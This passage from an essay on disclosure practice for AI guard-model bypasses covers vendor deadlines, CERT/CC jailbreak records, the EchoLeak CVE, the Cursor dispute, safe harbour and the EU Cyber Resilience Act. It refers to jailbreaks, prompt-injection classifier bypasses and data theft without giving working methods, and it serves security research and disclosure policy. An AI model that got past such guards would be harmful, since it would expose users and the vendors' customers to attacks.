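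Some vendors had more time than these numbers suggest. Mindgard's advisories named no technique, so an attacker could not have done much with them. The details of the Prompt Shields bypass seem to have come out in October 2024, at least 117 days after the report. The details for Meta, Protect AI and Vijil came out in a paper in April 2025, about two to seven weeks after the reports. Counting to those dates, Microsoft had more than the conventional 90 days, and the other three still had much less.

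A 90-day deadline gives the vendor a fair chance to act before publication and protects users from a vendor that would otherwise never fix the flaw. If the vendor agrees to publication on day 14, nobody has broken the convention. Protect AI and Vijil reportedly agreed to the publication of the 2025 paper, so it would be wrong to say that Mindgard ambushed them.

It is less clear that this consent covered the earlier advisories, because the vendors may have agreed to the paper in April, after Mindgard had published the short versions in March. For its consent to cover the advisory, Meta would have had to read the report and agree within two days, which is possible but fast for a large company. A company may also consent because it regards the bypass as an expected miss and doesn't plan to fix anything, whereas a vendor of ordinary software that agreed to publication on day 14 would usually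 have a patch ready.

In most of these cases, the reporters gave less time than their own policies allow, although the policies may be newer than the reports. Mindgard promises a 90-day deadline near the start of its disclosure policy, but further down it plans to publish 30 days after the first report, with extensions of up to 30 days for vendors that are making progress. The 90 days may include two extensions.

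In the part of its policy on AI flaws, Mindgard accepts that retraining takes time and will consider this when a vendor asks for an extension, provided the vendor protects users in the meantime, for example with a filter. It may reject a fix that can be bypassed by slightly rewording the prompt. Both rules are sensible, but they fit an LLM better than a guard. When the flawed product is itself a filter, the temporary protection would have to be a second filter in front of it or a step that cleans up the text.

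HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* sets a 60-day disclosure period, or 45 days if the vendor doesn't respond. The 60 days start when HiddenLayer discovers the flaw or learns of it, so a vendor that hears about it two weeks later has 46 days left. Yet HiddenLayer asks people who find flaws in its own products to give it at least 90 days' notice before telling anyone else. If HiddenLayer needs the extra time because retraining a classifier is slow, so do the other guard makers it reports on.

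### AVID and CERT/CC records

Flaws in conventional software usually have a public record, separate from the reporter's blog, where users can look up the affected versions and the fix. Records of guard bypasses are much less detailed. For example, the AVID entry for Mindgard's report on Microsoft's text filter lists no impact and omits Microsoft's acknowledgement, the moderate rating and the mitigations that followed. Someone who read only that entry might conclude that Microsoft had ignored the report.

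The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has a better format, with a separate entry for each vendor. Its fullest record of this kind concerns jailbreaks of LLMs rather than guards. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) describes two methods that worked in almost the same form on services from many companies. One affected eight services and the other seven. CERT/CC told most of the vendors on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published on April 25, which gave most vendors 50 days but X only 17.

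Of the seven vendors with an entry, only DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provided a statement. It called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X record no statement. Microsoft has no entry, although the note lists its Copilot among the affected services.

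The note also contradicts itself. Its section on solutions says that "various affected vendors" provided statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but the individual entries contain only one statement and describe no changes. Some vendors may have told CERT/CC privately that they had made changes and did not want to be quoted. A customer could not tell from the note whether a particular service was still affected.

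CERT/CC also helped with the Trojan Source disclosure in 2021, which went better. All nineteen suppliers confirmed receipt, and many joined CERT/CC's private message board, where they could compare fixes. CERT/CC's involvement therefore doesn't guarantee a useful record unless vendors contribute to it. Compiler makers had a patch to announce, whereas chatbot makers could at best have said that the jailbreak no longer worked in its original wording.

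### Why EchoLeak received a CVE number

The CVE programme seems to judge AI products by the same definition as other software, which mainly concerns harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. EchoLeak easily fits that definition because Aim Labs showed how an attacker could steal data after getting past Microsoft's classifier. The bypass alone would have shown only that the classifier had made a mistake.

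Microsoft's own rules also made EchoLeak more likely to receive a CVE number. Vendors normally issue the CVE numbers for their own products, and Microsoft's 2024 policy of issuing them for cloud flaws that need no action from customers covers only critical flaws. A guard bypass reported alone will rarely be rated critical.

The severity threshold makes sense for hosted services. Customers use CVE numbers mainly to find out whether they need to update something, and they cannot update Prompt Shields themselves. The case for a CVE number is much stronger for an open-weight guard. Many people still download the first Prompt Guard, and a CVE record that listed it as affected and Prompt Guard 2 as the replacement would give their security teams a reason to check which version they use. It would not reach everyone, since the tools companies use to scan for known flaws may ignore model files.

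A missing CVE number is also weak evidence that anyone has decided a bypass is not a vulnerability. When none of the Trojan Source suppliers would issue a number, Boucher asked MITRE, which runs the CVE programme and handles requests when no supplier will. MITRE issued two numbers the same day, against the Unicode text standard rather than any product. The request needed only a correctly formatted email, and MITRE did not appear to assess whether the flaw was real.

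A researcher with a repeatable bypass of Prompt Guard could try the same thing, though MITRE might refuse, since it may be stricter now than in 2021. Mindgard's advisories on guard models list no CVE numbers, and it is unclear whether the company ever asked for any. Its policy is that it may request one "if appropriate".

### Mindgard's register

No set of guard bypasses has a record comparable to Mindgard's public register, the most tempting source for a comparison with conventional software. By Mindgard's count in November 2026, vendors had accepted 85% of its 156 reports and patched 74% of those they accepted.

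None of the top 15 entries on the list is a guard model bypass. The closest is a bypass of a scanner for files saved by Joblib, a programming library, but that scanner checks files for dangerous code and doesn't classify text. The other 141 records may include some guard bypasses, but the totals wouldn't distinguish them, because a patched classifier is counted the same way as a patched memory error.

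The totals suggest that the same company gets much clearer answers when it reports conventional flaws. Its guard advisories record neither acceptance nor a fix. Better record-keeping since then may explain some of this difference. The result of fixing a memory error is also easier to record than that of retraining a guard, and the register has no category for a partial fix.

The share of patched flaws also isn't final. Some of the unpatched ones may be only weeks old, and the 15 at the top are still marked "Upcoming". Vendors may eventually patch most of them.

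### The Cursor dispute

Vendors can also leave flaws in conventional software unpatched for months. According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, the company told the coding-tool maker Cursor in December 2025 that just opening a folder of somebody else's code could run a malicious program hidden in it. HackerOne, which handles reports for Cursor, reproduced the problem. More than six months and nearly 200 releases later, Cursor had not patched the flaw or acknowledged it publicly, so Mindgard published the details in 2026.

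Almost none of the usual reasons for leaving a guard bypass unfixed apply to this flaw, which behaves the same way every time, has a serious consequence, and can be fixed without retraining a model. Mindgard lists several other programs whose developers fixed the same kind of flaw by restricting the search for the helper program to trusted locations.

Cursor gave a detailed public answer, to the news site Dark Reading, only after Mindgard published. According to Mindgard's account of that answer, Cursor considers the report outside both its bounty programme and its definition of a security issue. It expects customers to judge whether a folder of code is safe to open, and it recommends a setting called Workspace Trust for code from unknown sources. It also admitted that it should have told Mindgard its decision directly.

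Cursor's argument resembles Microsoft's advice to check the customer's settings when a guard misses an attack. Mindgard replies that Workspace Trust is off by default, that turning it on disables much of what people buy the product for, and that Cursor has not shown that it blocks this attack. The reply seems right, at least about the default, because customers can hardly share responsibility for a risk they have never heard of. But Mindgard is a party to the dispute and sells security for AI products. It is unclear whether Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

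Cursor fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, but declined to fix a conventional software flaw. One company's record is limited evidence, but it suggests that what a vendor considers its responsibility can matter more than whether the flaw involves a model.

Conventional disclosure has also become harder since people began using AI to find bugs. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, in the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, reports that some bounty programmes have shut down and others have banned AI-written reports, and that the time developers spend sorting through such reports may delay patches. A vendor that takes two months to answer a report about its guard in late 2026 may be just as slow to answer all its other security reports.

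### Warning other vendors

A bypass of one guard often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one vendor may leave the rest exposed. Hackett and colleagues bypassed six guards with largely the same methods. In conventional software, researchers who find a shared flaw tell all the affected vendors before publishing, as the Trojan Source team did.

A research group did the same for AI products after finding a way to copy part of the internal workings of commercial language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how the researchers worked with the companies whose products they had attacked until mitigations were in place. They also sent advance copies of the paper to every company that might be affected, including some whose products they could not confirm were vulnerable. Another team had independently found the same weakness at about the same time,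 which strengthens the case for early warning, because an attacker could have found it too.

This is a good model for guard bypasses. Testing every guard on the market is expensive, and some vendors sell only to businesses, but sending each vendor a draft takes little effort. Kanwat reportedly warned the makers of five guards. Schulz and Yeung do not mention notifying anyone about EchoGram. They expected the technique to work widely, which gave them a strong reason to warn even makers whose guards they had not tested.

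The main danger of warning more vendors is that somebody will leak the flaw. Boucher and Anderson found two recipients of their confidential report experimenting with the attack in public before the embargo ended. A leak would matter less for a guard bypass that was already partly known, such as one that uses invisible characters, than for a new method.

Bounty payments can also discourage researchers from warning others. A bounty programme usually pays one researcher for one report and restricts what that person may tell others while the vendor works on a fix. Boucher found that companies typically pay nothing for flaws reported through CERT/CC. A researcher who wants the money therefore has an incentive to report to each paying vendor separately and contact CERT/CC later, if at all. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) calls this conflict of incentives potentially dangerous.

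Boucher recommends that bounty programmes also pay for reports that arrive through a shared channel. This would help less with guard models than with compilers, because many guard makers pay nothing for bypasses, so reporters have less to lose by going to CERT/CC first. Security companies benefit mostly from publicity, which they can still get after a joint embargo, though they may worry that a competitor will publish first.

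Publication also warns vendors that nobody thought to contact. The makers of Julia, a programming language for scientific work, were not on the Trojan Source team's confidential list, but they read the paper and adopted the defence it recommended. An advisory that names no technique can't help other vendors in this way. A guard maker that read Mindgard's short advisory on Protect AI in March 2025 would have learned that a bypass existed, but not whether its own product was affected.

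### Safe harbour

Researchers can often look for bugs in ordinary software on a private copy. A complete test of a hosted guard, however, involves attacking both the guard and an LLM behind it. The guard and the LLM may belong to different companies, so permission from one may not be enough.

HiddenLayer offers researchers some of the more complete legal protection among guard makers. It promises not to take legal action over good-faith research under its policy, including claims that a researcher broke anti-hacking laws or bypassed technical protections. It also waives the parts of its terms of service that would interfere with such research. The promise covers its detection product and its scanner for model files.

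One condition of HiddenLayer's promise is that researchers report a finding as soon as possible, and within 24 hours at most. This suits someone who finds an exposed database, but someone testing a classifier may need weeks of experiments to know whether one strange result is a repeatable bypass, and could miss the deadline without realising that the 24 hours had begun. HiddenLayer also points out that its promise does not bind other companies. If a researcher tests its guard in front of another company's LLM, that company could still close the researcher's account for sending forbidden prompts.

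Piao and colleagues note that AI vendors have drawn criticism for lacking safe harbours, and that others have called for legal protection, standard reports and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. Longpre and colleagues proposed all three in 2025. Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules. Vendors would run reporting programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and protect people who act in good faith. A coordination centre would send each report to everyone affected.

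Of the practices used in conventional software disclosure, a standard form would probably help most with guard models, and it would be the easiest to introduce. Many disagreements about guard bypasses come from missing details, such as which version the researcher tested, what threshold the guard used, how many prompts it had caught before the researcher altered them, and whether an LLM still followed the altered ones. A form can't force a vendor to reply, but it could include a space for the reply, so readers could see if the vendor hadn't given one.

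The coordination centre is a good idea in principle, but CERT/CC already does part of the job, and six of the seven vendors listed in its 2025 note left no statement. A new centre would probably get as few responses unless customers or regulators expected vendors to answer. Broad reporting programmes would help researchers whose findings vendors now reject as out of scope, but they would also bring in many more weak reports, which staff already struggle to sort.

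### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Starting on September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require makers of software and connected devices to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to the authorities. A manufacturer will have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report will be due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

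A researcher's private report of a guard bypass, however complete and convincing, would not normally trigger these duties to notify the authorities. The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission, and a researcher testing a guard in good faith is not a malicious actor.

The answer is less clear if a vendor's logs show real attackers using a known bypass. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a repeatable method of getting past a guard could fit that definition. But guards regularly miss real attacks, so if every miss counted, a large vendor would have to send warnings constantly and the authorities would learn little from them. Regulators will probably expect more, such as a method that works on most prompts or an attack that caused real harm, but this is a guess until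 they say so or a case tests the question.

Many guards may also fall outside the Act. It covers products with digital elements, including remote services that a product needs to work, but not cloud services in general. Prompt Shields and Model Armor are sold as separate cloud services, so the Act probably doesn't cover them, although other EU rules apply to cloud providers. A guard built into software that a company sells is more likely to be covered. Prompt Guard, which is free to download, is harder to classify. The Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but Meta is a commercial company and attaches its own licence conditions.

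The duties that begin in December 2027 could matter more to people who report bypasses. Manufacturers will then need to have a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, deal with vulnerabilities without delay, and publish information about the ones they have fixed. If the duties cover a guard model and a repeatable bypass counts as a vulnerability, its manufacturer could no longer improve the model quietly and leave customers unsure whether the reported bypass still works.
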